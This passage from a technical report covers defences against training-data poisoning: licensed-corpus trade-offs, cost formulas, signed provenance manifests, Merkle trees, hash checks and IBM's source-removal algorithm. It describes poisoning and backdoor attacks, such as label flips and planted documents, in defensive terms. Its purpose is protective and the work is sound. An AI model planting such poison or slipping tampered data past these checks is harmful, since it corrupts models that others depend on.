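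By the same calculation, post-training data would cost much less. Twenty thousand answers of 300 words each total six million words, which would cost about $13,000 at Kandpal and Raffel's rate. Many companies could afford even fifty times that rate.

### Buying books and scanning them

Anthropic found a cheaper way to get text with known authors: it bought print books, many of them used. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors, the company spent many millions of dollars on millions of books. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. These amounts suggest a price of dollars or tens of dollars per book, though the order gives no exact figure.

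Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works.

According to the order, Anthropic bought the books because it had become less keen on pirated ones for legal reasons. The case did not concern poisoning, but the purchase would also have helped against it, because nobody can change a printed book from a distance the way an anonymous uploader can change a file in a pirate library. Second-hand books also have the advantages of an old archive, although Anthropic can no longer check a scan against the copy it came from.

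The case also matters when estimating the cost of restricting sources, because a restriction may pay for itself even if it prevents no attacks. A company that avoids a lawsuit by buying its data shouldn't count the whole purchase as a security cost.

### Delay

Negotiating a licence delays data collection, whereas a crawler can start immediately. The French news agency AFP said its 2025 agreement with the AI company Mistral followed "months of in-depth discussions". Vetting an annotation firm and running a trial batch can easily take another two months, and hiring annotators usually takes longer.

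Sorting free material takes time too. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text whose licences let anyone use it for any purpose. They searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with an open licence, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand because on many pages the open licence covered only a picture. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 470,000 hours of video. A security review of the same sources would also have to establish who can write to each one.

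One dataset published in June 2025 contained text collected only up to late 2024, so its newest text was already about six months old. That delay matters for a model that answers questions about tax law, but hardly at all for one that reads X-rays.

### What happens to the model's scores

Researchers have trained several language models entirely on openly licensed or public-domain text. These models are the best available evidence of what a developer loses by giving up most of the web.

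Kandpal and colleagues drew on 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, wikis and code. Filtering cut the text from 7.6 to 1.8 terabytes. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared each with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The scores below are percentages averaged over 11 tests.

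| Model | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Llama 1 and Llama 2 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| Best of the other models compared | 54.5 (OpenLLaMA) | 58.8 (DeepSeek LLM) |

These figures show no loss of performance from restricting the sources, but the comparison favours Comma in two ways. First, two of the 11 tests measure programming, at which Comma was far better than the other models. Without them, the smaller-budget Comma averages 58.9, about a point below Llama 1, OpenLLaMA and two others. It did worst on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday scenes continue, with 62.6 against 70 to 78 for the rest. Second, the other models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become much better at selecting web text. Qwen3 8B, which Kandpal and colleagues include as a modern reference point, scored 71.3, though it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

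A fairer test changes only the training text. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on 300 billion tokens from each of nine datasets. The table shows results for the three permissively licensed datasets and FineWeb-Edu, a well-filtered selection of ordinary web pages. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25.

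| Training text | Average of 11 tests | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| MixtureVitae | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Comma's training text | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Common Corpus, English part | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Training on Comma's text lowers the average score by about seven points. Training the FineWeb-Edu model on a trillion tokens instead of 300 billion raised its average by only about three points, so more than tripling the training would not obviously close the gap. FineWeb-Edu also wasn't the best web dataset in the comparison. But the models are small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and the tests don't cover programming, where Comma does well, or long answers.

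Common Corpus came last in the controlled comparison, although it is the largest of these collections at about two trillion tokens. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Corpus* that two small models trained on the corpus performed about as well as others of their size. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence, but it used only the English part of the corpus, whose main attraction is its range of languages.

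*MixtureVitae* (2025) nearly closes the gap with a mixture of permissively licensed text and a large amount of machine-written instruction and reasoning material. Its average depends on MMLU and one other test that rewards such material. On the remaining nine tests, FineWeb-Edu scores 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. For a developer worried about poisoning, machine-written text also brings back outside influence that the restriction was supposed to remove. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile, though they did so because they doubted its licence.

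Trial runs can mislead a developer choosing between corpora. In Kandpal and colleagues' small test, with 28 billion tokens, Comma's text was only three points behind FineWeb, the broader dataset that FineWeb-Edu comes from. Nezhurina and colleagues found that gaps tend to widen as models grow. But MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom at their smallest model size and came close to FineWeb-Edu at their largest.

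*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. It was the best of the openly licensed models near its size, but it still trailed the larger Comma models and models trained on legally riskier text.

The loss can be much smaller in fine-tuning, where the model has already learned the language. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison in which training on only the permissively licensed articles (1,431 of 2,657) lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.1. The drop may come entirely from having less data, so an organisation that replaced the lost articles with bought ones might lose no accuracy.

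### Licence filters and trust filters

All these corpora select text by its licence, which is a poor guide to whether an attacker could have written it. In the mixture that trained the first Comma model, about 43% of the tokens came from wikis, Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions, open-source code and a public chat channel. Strangers can contribute to all of these, and many contributors use pseudonyms. The corpus also includes articles from Tasnim, a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, because Tasnim publishes under a suitable licence, though an organisation selecting for trust would probably have left them out.

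The final part of training needs particular care because little clean text follows to weaken what the model learns then. For its last 13.5 billion tokens, TinyComma was trained on a mixture that was 70% Wikimedia text. The developers had good reason to consider this text high-quality, but it is exposed to the timed edits described earlier.

Narrow sourcing may make poisoning easier if it leads developers to repeat their data. Kandpal and colleagues didn't have a trillion tokens of good text, so they repeated most of their sources six times, and about twice as often for the longer run. If training on one poisoned document six times has the same effect as training on six different ones, an attacker who needs 250 would have to plant only about 42. The experiments described earlier didn't test this, and repeated copies may well be less effective than varied ones. Until someone tests it, developers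 should check repeated sources more strictly than sources they use once.

Licence labels are also an unreliable record of origin. People often repost somebody else's work under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They rejected several large collections for this reason, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers that Langlais and colleagues relied on for much of their scientific text.

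A trust filter would keep different sources from a licence filter. It could keep newspapers and modern textbooks, which are under copyright but come from identifiable editors, if the developer paid for them. It would have to discard or closely check Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and most public code, which probably account for much of Comma's skill at programming. The loss from a security restriction could therefore be smaller or larger than seven points. The licence experiments show that a model can reach a useful standard without most of the web, and that the choice and mixing of sources matter as much as the restriction.

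### Languages, topics and rare cases

Text from restricted sources is scarcest outside English. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) provides 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained, along with about 207 billion tokens of English. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that much Dutch is enough to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, enough for a model with nearly 8 billion. Only nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each in Common Corpus. A developer working in any other language will have to accept a smaller model, train on text translated from English, or use the open web.

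Coverage of subjects is also uneven. Patents make up over a third of the filtered Common Pile, and Kandpal and colleagues had to cut their share of the training mixture to about 4%. Personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport are scarce, which may explain the poor HellaSwag scores. A model trained on this data might explain a court judgment well but be little help with mending a bicycle. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that performance drops on dialects with little coverage and on topics with unbalanced text, and that balanced fine-tuning data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

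Some of the best-run websites now block crawlers. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that terms of service restrict 45% of C4, a common web dataset, and that its better sources are disproportionately likely to block crawlers outright. These are often the sites with editors and moderators, which a buyer concerned about poisoning would most want, and the buyer now has to pay for a licence to use them.

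Rare cases are a particular problem for self-collection. Suppose a hospital collects 50,000 of its own scans, and a certain tumour appears in one scan out of 10,000. It can expect about five examples, all from the same machines and the same part of the country. Its classifier may do badly on that tumour, and a test set drawn from the same scans would contain too few cases to reveal it. The hospital could buy 200 more examples from other hospitals, but a false example has the most influence where there are so few. With only 200 scans, though, a radiologist could check each one against the patient's biopsy report.

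### A budget for 20,000 examples

A hypothetical company wants 20,000 questions with expert answers to fine-tune an assistant. The vendor's rate of $130 an hour comes from Mercor's figures, and all the other numbers are invented for illustration. Writing an example takes 15 minutes, so the set takes 5,000 hours. The company's own staff cost $100 an hour with overheads and take three minutes to read an existing example.

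| Route | Work | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 300 staff hours to choose and clean a public dataset | $30,000 | 1 week |
| Open, with every example read | The same, plus 1,000 staff hours of reading | $130,000 | 4 weeks |
| Bought | 5,000 vendor hours, plus 500 staff hours of vetting and re-checking | $700,000 | 13 weeks |
| In-house | 5,000 staff hours, 1,000 hours of recruitment and supervision, $50,000 for software and secure storage | $650,000 | 29 weeks |

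The times are based on ten people working on the project for 30 hours a week. The vendor supplies 50 experts for 20 hours a week after eight weeks of vetting and negotiation, and the in-house team takes 12 weeks to recruit.

The cost difference between buying and in-house work is too small to matter much. If the vendor charged $120 an hour, the two would cost the same. A company with a product to launch may choose whichever is faster. In-house work becomes more attractive if the company will need more examples next year, because it will already have the team and the software. The cost difference between either of these routes and the open one is much larger.

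### When the extra cost is worth paying

Restricting the sources is worth the money when

extra cost < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L*

where *p*₁ is the chance that poisoned data causes serious harm during the model's working life if the company uses open data, *p*₂ is the same chance with restricted data, and *L* is the loss from such an attack. The loss includes retraining, withdrawing the product, compensation and lost customers. If the restriction also makes the model worse, the cost of the additional errors belongs on the left. An accuracy loss of 1.2 points means about 1,200 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions, or $60,000 if each mistake costs $50.

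In the example, in-house sourcing costs $620,000 more than the open route. The table, which also uses illustrative figures, shows the most a company should pay to restrict its sources at different levels of loss and risk reduction.

| Loss from an attack | Risk falls by 0.1 points | By 1 point | By 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
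| $100 million | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |

Only three of the nine combinations justify spending $620,000. The answer depends most on the fall in risk, because the company knows least about it. Halving the time needed to write each example would cut the extra cost to $370,000, but the same three combinations would justify it. A company can usually estimate its loss to within a factor of ten from what the model is allowed to do. But the probability of an attack could be 0.1% or 10%, and there are too few documented attacks to estimate a rate.

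It is therefore better to use the formula to find how much in-house sourcing must lower the risk to pay for itself. With a loss of $10 million, it must lower the risk by at least 6.2 percentage points, which is hard to believe for an assistant that drafts marketing emails. With a loss of $100 million, the minimum is 0.62 points, which is plausible for an assistant that writes code for a bank. The reduction may also be smaller than it looks, or even negative, since *p*₂ includes the risk of a dishonest annotator or a break-in at the vendor.

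Restricting the sources should often be compared with a cheaper precaution. Reading every open example costs $100,000 and should remove most crude poison, so the other $520,000 for in-house work has to be justified by poison that a reader wouldn't recognise. Much of the $620,000 may also buy better answers rather than security. If the company would have paid experts anyway because the public answers weren't good enough, the security cost of the bought route is only the $50,000 for vetting and re-checking. If poisoning would cause a $10 million loss, that $50,000 is worth paying if it lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point.

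## Keeping a provenance record

Paying for carefully sourced data is of little use if somebody can later change it unnoticed. A provenance record lets a company detect such changes and, if staff keep it properly, find out who made the legitimate ones. It works for open, bought and in-house data, and costs little compared with restricting the sources. The company has to start the record early, because nobody can be sure later what a file looked like when it arrived.

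### What to write down when an item arrives

The first entry for an item gives its source, the time, the collector and the licence. The source and the collector are often different. For a crawled page, the source is the web address and the collector is the company's crawler, whose version number belongs in the entry. For a bought answer, the source is the worker's account at the vendor. The company should keep the licence's name and a dated copy of its terms, since a website can change them. Each annotator should appear under a code, with the list matching codes to names stored elsewhere, because the company may have to delete personal data and cannot easily remove it from a permanent record.

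The program that receives the file should hash it immediately. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the file, and changing one comma gives a completely different result. *Trainwreck* (2023), which presents an attack that degrades image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512. It warns that attackers may be able to pad a poisoned file until its hash under MD5, an older method, matches the original's. The practical attacks on MD5 let someone create two files with the same hash, but not match the hash of an existing file, so they matter most when the attacker also supplied the original.

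The company also has to decide what to hash. A hash of the whole file as it arrived will reveal any later change. A hash of only the pixel values ignores harmless changes to the rest of the file, such as the loss of the notes a camera embeds, but it also won't reveal tampering with those notes. The company can easily store both hashes.

### The manifest and its signature

A manifest is a list of a dataset's items with their hashes and provenance. It reveals missing and extra files, which separate hashes would not. Each item's hash should cover the label, source and licence as well as the file, or an attacker could change a recording's label from "truck" to "car" without changing the hash. The company should also use a fixed order and format for the fields, because two programs that write the same entry differently will produce different hashes.

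Someone responsible for the dataset then signs the manifest by using a secret key to compute a code from it, called a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this manifest, and a certificate from a recognised authority links the key to a person or company. One signature covers every item because the manifest contains all the hashes.

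### Writing each change as a new entry

Staff should never overwrite an entry. The NSA recommends recording each lasting change to an item, such as a crop or a resize, in a new entry. For temporary changes, such as random crops that the training program makes in memory, staff need to record only the program's version and settings.

Suppose a company records traffic with roadside microphones, and a reviewer corrects the label of one clip. The details below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

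| | Recording | First label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 18,204 | 18,377 | 31,950 |
| Time (2026) | 3 March, 08:14 | 4 March, 10:40 | 19 March, 15:02 |
| Made and signed by | Microphone 12 | Annotator A17 | Reviewer R3 |
| Hash of the audio | 9f2c… | 9f2c… | 9f2c… |
| Label | None | Truck | Car |
| Reason | New recording | First labelling | Two other annotators heard a car |
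| Earlier entry | None | 18,204 | 18,377 |
| Licence | Company's own recording | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The audio hash is the same in all three entries, so nobody has altered the recording. The company issues a new manifest with the label "car" and keeps the old one so it can still tell which label a model trained in mid-March learned from. If the correction was wrong, the company knows whom to ask.

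If someone had typed "car" over "truck" in the label file, there would be no third entry, and the file would no longer match the manifest. Such edits can do a lot of damage. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), changing 48 labels from truck to car in a dataset of about 9,600 traffic recordings made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks are rare. The 48 clips were about a quarter of the trucks it trained on, so the attack would need more labels in a larger dataset. Dahme also wrote a program that hashes every recording together with its label and checks the hashes before training, and it stopped when given the altered labels.

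Automatic changes don't need an entry for every item. If a filter removes 200,000 of a million documents, one entry can record the filter's version and settings and the hashes of the manifests before and after. An entry for merging two datasets lists both manifests. Each decision by a person should have its own entry, since a dishonest annotator may change only a few dozen items.

### Checking one file in a million

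A company can use a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, to prove that one file belongs to a dataset without handing over the whole manifest. With four files, a program hashes each file, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It then hashes those two new values together to get a single value, the root. Any change to a file changes the root.

With 1,048,576 files, the tree has 20 levels of pairing, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. To check one file, an auditor needs the file, the root and the neighbouring hash at each level:

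20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

The auditor hashes the file, hashes the result together with the first neighbour, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the last result equals the root, the file is in the dataset. A plain list of all the hashes would take about 34 megabytes. For a billion documents, the list would take 32 gigabytes, but a proof needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The tree also makes changes easier to find. Someone comparing two copies of the dataset can start at the root and follow the branch where the hashes differ, which leads to a single altered file among a million in 20 steps. After a legitimate change to one file, the program has to recompute only 21 hashes, including the file's own.

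The company can prove that an item is absent if it sorts the items by identifier before building the tree. It can then show an auditor the two neighbouring items that the missing one would fall between. A company that keeps all its data in one place and already hashes everything before each run only needs an ordinary signed list.

### The log and the check before training

The entries go into an append-only log, which lets staff add entries but not change existing ones undetected. In a simple version, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An administrator with full access could still rebuild the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash somewhere the administrator doesn't control, such as to an auditor or a public log. Dahme suggests git, a version-control program, as one place to publish it, but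 a git repository run by the same administrator would add little protection, because the administrator could rewrite its history.

The NSA accepts that organisations may have to delete old data. An append-only log allows this, because they can delete the file and leave its entry and hash in place.

The agencies' advice to check the signed database before every run, and to stop if the check fails, leaves the details to the organisation. The training program should make sure that:

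- an authorised person signed the manifest
- it is the latest approved manifest in the log
- every file matches its hash
- the folder contains no files that are missing from the manifest.

The second check, that the manifest is the latest one, is easy to forget. Suppose the company finds 300 poisoned items, removes them and signs a new manifest. If an intruder then restores the old files and the old manifest, they will pass every other check because the old signature is still valid.

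Checking data only on delivery misses any changes insiders make later. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) cite the intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, and recommend checking before every use if possible. Teams can save time by reusing an earlier result when nothing has changed, but *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) warns that this depends on a complete list of inputs, and such lists are often wrong. For example, if nobody recorded a filter's list of banned words as an input, someone could change that list and the old approval would still appear to apply.

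### Microsoft's VAMP

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system that combines most of these methods. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, adapted it from an earlier system for tracing photographs, video and audio. A dataset's publisher creates a signed manifest with an identifier, the location of the master copy, a copyright notice and the hashes. The manifest can be stored inside the data file or in a separate file beside it, such as training.csv.man for training.csv.

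VAMP records changes in what Stokes and colleagues call transformation manifests, which point to the manifests of earlier versions. A fine-tuned model's manifest can point to that of the model it started from, and a trained model's manifest to those of its training and validation data. A buyer can follow these pointers to the original sources. VAMP also adds each manifest, or its hash, to a public ledger. The ledger establishes the order in which manifests were published. Signatures alone can't do this reliably because an attacker can set the signing computer's clock to any date.

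Publishers can hash a large dataset in chunks, so that the training program can check each batch of examples as it loads. But developers usually choose the batch size by experiment, so the publisher may have to prepare separate hashes for every size they might use.

Stokes and colleagues describe a working web service but no attacks on it, and they don't measure how much VAMP slows training. They also assume that VAMP's computers and software, and the authorities that issue certificates, are secure. The system only addresses changes made after the publisher has signed, which is narrower than the title's claim to prevent poisoning.

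### Signing each item with its label

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, proposed a simpler method in which the organisation signs each pair of data and label, so that any later change to either invalidates the signature. They acknowledge that clean-label attackers and dishonest annotators can still poison the data. Two other kinds of tampering also leave every signature valid, but a signed manifest and a log would reveal them.

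| What the attacker does | Does signing each pair stop it? |
|---|---|
| Edits a stored image or label | Yes |
| Alters an image before labelling, so that its label is correct | No |
| Gets hired as an annotator and gives false labels | No |
| Alters images and also gives false labels | No |
| Deletes some pairs or adds copies of others | No, but a signed manifest would reveal it |
| Restores an older signed label | No, but checking the latest manifest in the log would reveal it |

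Raff and colleagues point out that the remaining attackers can affect only new data, so the organisation can return to an earlier version it knows to be good. That helps if the organisation can tell when the attack began. They also recommend giving each item to several annotators, which makes a dishonest annotator less effective.

They argued for signatures partly because they thought most companies face little risk of poisoning and shouldn't pay for anything more elaborate. They considered poisoning by outsiders with limited knowledge unrealistic, and doubted that attackers would bother with an attack that required changing a lot of data. The later experiments with 250 documents weaken that argument, but signatures are cheap enough to be worth having anyway.

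Signing the manifest usually takes less storage than signing every pair. The NSA recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge, and these are large. Under ML-DSA-65, the standard that Dahme uses, each signature takes 3,309 bytes, so signing a million pairs separately would take about 3.3 gigabytes, while the manifest needs only one signature. Separate signatures are still useful for people's decisions, because they identify who approved each label.

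### Recording a whole training pipeline, and the overhead

Protecting only the dataset leaves the rest of the pipeline exposed, since an attacker could alter the cleaning program or a half-trained model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system, built at the chip-maker Intel, that signs a statement for every step, recording the settings and hashes of the inputs and outputs. The software runs in a protected part of the processor, isolated from the machine's operator, and signs with a key created there. Each signed statement includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its data.

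Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two fairly small language models, and they call these tests preliminary. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, mostly from writing manifests. Its protection is also weaker on graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models.

Hashing can take a noticeable amount of time. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate, a single processor would need more than three hours to hash four terabytes of text, though the work could be split across several.

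The Sentry system moves the hashing to the graphics processor and checks the data as it loads. Training programs shuffle their data, so Sentry uses a hash that gives the same total whatever order the items arrive in. Batches often mix items from several suppliers, so Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the total that supplier signed. The table shows the overhead for two small datasets, loaded 32 items at a time.

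| | 50,000 small images | 40,000 short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data-processing time, ordinary processor | 41% | 76% |
| Share of data-processing time, Sentry | 13% | 5% |
| Extra storage | 6.5% | 5% |

The time figures are shares of the time spent loading and preparing data, so the effect on total training time should be smaller. The storage figures are high because each image is only 32 by 32 pixels and needs a 64-byte hash. The same hash would add less than 0.1% to a 100-kilobyte photograph.

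Sentry's total for a dataset is complete only when all the items have passed through. By then, the model has already trained on anything an attacker altered, and the team has to discard that work. Checking everything beforehand avoids this, but it means reading the data twice, and someone could still change a file between the check and training. For a long and expensive run, it makes sense to check the data both before and during training.

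Some developers want to trace individual examples further, into the training batches and saved versions of the model. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) presents FG-Trac, an add-on that does this, and reports that models trained on two medical datasets predicted as well with it as without it. This much detail is probably worthwhile only in fields such as medicine, where someone may later have to account for a particular patient's scan.

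### Choosing a format

A company can keep its internal log in any format, but buyers and auditors need records that their software can read. The current formats were designed for different purposes and record different things.

| Format | What it describes | What it mainly records | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards | A whole dataset | Issuer, original source, dates and place of origin, method of collection, licence, consent, intended use | None for single items |
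| Croissant | A dataset and its files | Description, licence, file locations, layout of the fields, division into training and test sets | For files |
| SPDX dataset entry | A dataset as a component of a product | Supplier, licence, collection process, preparation, known biases, links to other components | For files or packages |
| CycloneDX dataset entry | A dataset used by a model or product | Contents, sensitivity, owners and people responsible, links to the model | For components |
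| C2PA content credentials | One media file | Who signed it, which tools made or edited it, which other files went into it | For the file, with a compulsory signature |

The Data Provenance Standards, from a group of large companies called the Data & Trust Alliance, are the most useful of these for questioning a vendor. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, helps software find and load a dataset. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing a program's components (a software bill of materials), and they suit companies that already keep such lists. RAND's *Data Provenance* suggests the machine learning version of CycloneDX, among other tools.

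C2PA records edits in the most detail, and some cameras can attach a C2PA record when they capture an image. Spoczynski and colleagues chose C2PA for Atlas but had to write their own software to produce the records automatically, because existing tools handled machine-learning models poorly.

None of the five was designed to record individual label changes, such as reviewer R3 changing one clip from "truck" to "car". A company needs its own log for that and can produce a Croissant file or a bill of materials from it when it delivers the dataset. To record the processing steps, it can use methods from software security. The in-toto format links signed records of successive steps, and Sigstore provides the signing tools and a public log. SLSA grades how far a buyer can trust the record of how a product was made. Many teams already use experiment trackers, which record much of the same information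 but usually without signatures.

### Hash checks on download

Hashes are also the standard defence against lapsed domains in image datasets that consist of web addresses. The curator publishes a hash of each image, and the user's program discards any download that doesn't match.

The check also rejects the many images that have changed for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, and downloaded it again in 2023.

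| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online and identical | 1.1 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

The check would have thrown away 62% of the images that were still available and left a third of the original dataset. Almost all of the changes to the discarded images were probably harmless, since websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues searched for tampering and found only one domain with a new owner, who was showing advertisements. The losses are also unlikely to be random, because sites that regularly update their pictures will tend to disappear from the dataset while neglected ones remain.

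A perceptual hash like COYO-700M's, which tolerates small changes, would keep many of these images, but attackers can fool it. Hashing the decoded pixels would keep only those whose files had changed without altering the pixels. Curators could avoid the problem by distributing the images instead of links, but cost, privacy and copyright make that difficult for most large datasets.

A company that downloads the dataset once, checks it and keeps its own copy will at least avoid further losses. It could also treat mismatches less strictly, discarding a changed image only if its domain has a new owner and checking the others further. This would keep more data but miss an attacker who had broken into a site without buying it. The NSA says curators should share the work by downloading their own lists again from time to time and reviewing or removing whatever has changed.

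Even a strict check is useless if the download software doesn't run it. The face datasets FaceScrub and PubFig have come with hashes for years, but Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one that could check the hashes.

### When the hashes match but the data is bad

If data is poisoned before it is signed, the signature will still verify. Dahme lists a compromised annotation vendor among the possible attackers, but the proposed defence would not stop one. If the vendor changes the 48 truck labels before the company builds its Merkle tree, the tree will contain the false labels, the root will match and training will begin. A separate accuracy figure for trucks would expose this attack, but it would miss a backdoor that needs a trigger. A supplier can also deliberately put false information in the record, and a signature will only show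 who provided it.

Late hashing creates the same problem. According to the startup Cleanlab, which RAND cites, organisations typically begin tracking data when it enters their systems, so the first hash is taken from data that may already have been tampered with. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and some of its domains had lapsed by the day of its release. If the curators had waited until that day to download and hash the images, an attacker could have replaced some of them first, and the hash check would then have accepted the poisoned images and rejected the originals.

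Hashes can mislead if they are computed from the wrong data. LAION-5B, a collection of several billion images, came with hashes of each image's web address and caption. These hashes stay the same even if the picture at that address is replaced. A buyer should therefore ask what data was hashed and when.

The company should decide how to handle missing information before training begins. The NSA recommends checking that the descriptions are complete and using reference data to fill gaps. Staff should mark anything they fill in as a reconstruction, with the date and the evidence, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for an observation. Items with no known source should stay out of training until someone has reviewed them. If the training program accepts them automatically, an attacker can avoid scrutiny of a file's origin by leaving the source field empty. For an old dataset, the company may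 have to record that the sources are unknown and start hashing from that point on.

Poisoned data is harder to notice when it is signed with a stolen key, because it appears to come from the key's owner. Each person and machine should have a separate key, preferably stored in a device that signs data without revealing the key, and two people should have to sign each new manifest. Sigstore instead links each signature to the signer's login and publishes it in a log, where the login's owner can look for signatures they didn't make.

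The log also limits the damage if someone steals a signing key. Suppose a thief copies a key on 3 March and the company finds out on 20 March. The thief can date a forged signature to February but cannot insert it among February's entries if an outside auditor already has the hashes from that month. The company can keep the entries from before 3 March, cancel the key and review everything signed with it since then. If the company doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to review everything signed with the key after the last entry it can confirm another way.

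## Using source records to find and remove poisoned data

Provenance records let a company sort its data by origin, although they can't keep out data that was poisoned before signing. One supplier's data can look suspicious as a group even when no single item does. If 1,000 suppliers each provide 100 items and one of them poisons 50, the poison makes up only 0.05% of the pooled dataset but half of that supplier's contribution.

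### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues at IBM turned this idea into an algorithm in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). The algorithm groups the data by a field in the provenance record that the attacker cannot change, such as the device or the user account. For example, a fraudster who misreports a card payment cannot choose the account it appears under.

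If the company has some data it trusts, because staff checked it by hand or collected it under close control, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the trusted data aside and group the rest by source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one source.
3. Test both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model without the source does better, remove that source for good.
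5. Repeat with the next source.

The number of training runs grows with the number of sources. An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, tests every item separately, which takes far more training and makes the effect of poison harder to see.

A company without trusted data has to test its models on data that may be poisoned. Baracaldo and colleagues randomly assign half of each source's data to training and half to evaluation. When they test a source, they remove its data from both halves so that an attacker cannot influence the test of the data they supplied.

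They illustrate the reason with a small simulation of 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones. Removing the poison from the training data moved the model's dividing line from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of 0. But accuracy on an evaluation set that still contained poison fell from 82% to 78%, so the algorithm would have kept the bad source. With the poison gone from the evaluation set too, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

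The main experiments used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and simulated ten honest devices and two compromised ones.

| | Synthetic data with two classes | Handwritten digits, 4 against 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Flips labels and moves points towards the other class | Calculates which points will do the most damage |
| Training points | 1,000, of which 200 poisoned | 120, of which 20 poisoned |
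| Trusted points at which the defence helped | 120 | 90, the fewest tested |
| Trusted points for nearly perfect results | 280 | 150 |

The digit results are less impressive than they look. A company with 150 trusted examples could have trained on those and ignored the 120 untrusted ones. The method is more useful when the trusted set is much smaller than the rest of the data.

The defence can also lower accuracy. In a test on the synthetic data with 50 points per device and one device in ten compromised, the defended model scored 83.4% and the undefended one 85.8%, presumably because the algorithm had thrown out uncompromised devices. When half the devices were compromised, the defended model scored 83.3% and the undefended one 50%, no better than guessing.

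The same group addressed this problem in a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They measured how much accuracy changed when they removed an honest group of data, and repeated this 20 times. They then removed a source only if its effect on accuracy was more than one standard deviation above the average of those changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, this rule still removes about 160 of every 1,000 honest sources. A threshold of three standard deviations would remove only one or two, but it would let more poisoned data through.

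When there are many sources, removing one hardly changes the model. The follow-up therefore suggests picking 10 to 20 other sources at random, training on them with and without the suspect source, and averaging the results over several repetitions. These small training runs can be done in parallel.

Without trusted data, two malicious sources can also protect each other. In another simulation, device A's poison moved the dividing line, and device B placed falsely labelled points between the true line and the new one. Removing A's data moved the line back, so the model's labels no longer matched B's false ones. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A's data look legitimate. Baracaldo and colleagues recommend rechecking the other sources whenever one turns out to be bad, since B is still detectable. In the worst case, this raises the number of checks from *k* to *k*² for *k* sources,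 so 1,000 suppliers would require a million checks. Even when sources didn't work together in this way, the version that needs no trusted data stopped helping once a quarter of the digit data was poisoned.

### Why a backdoor passes the test

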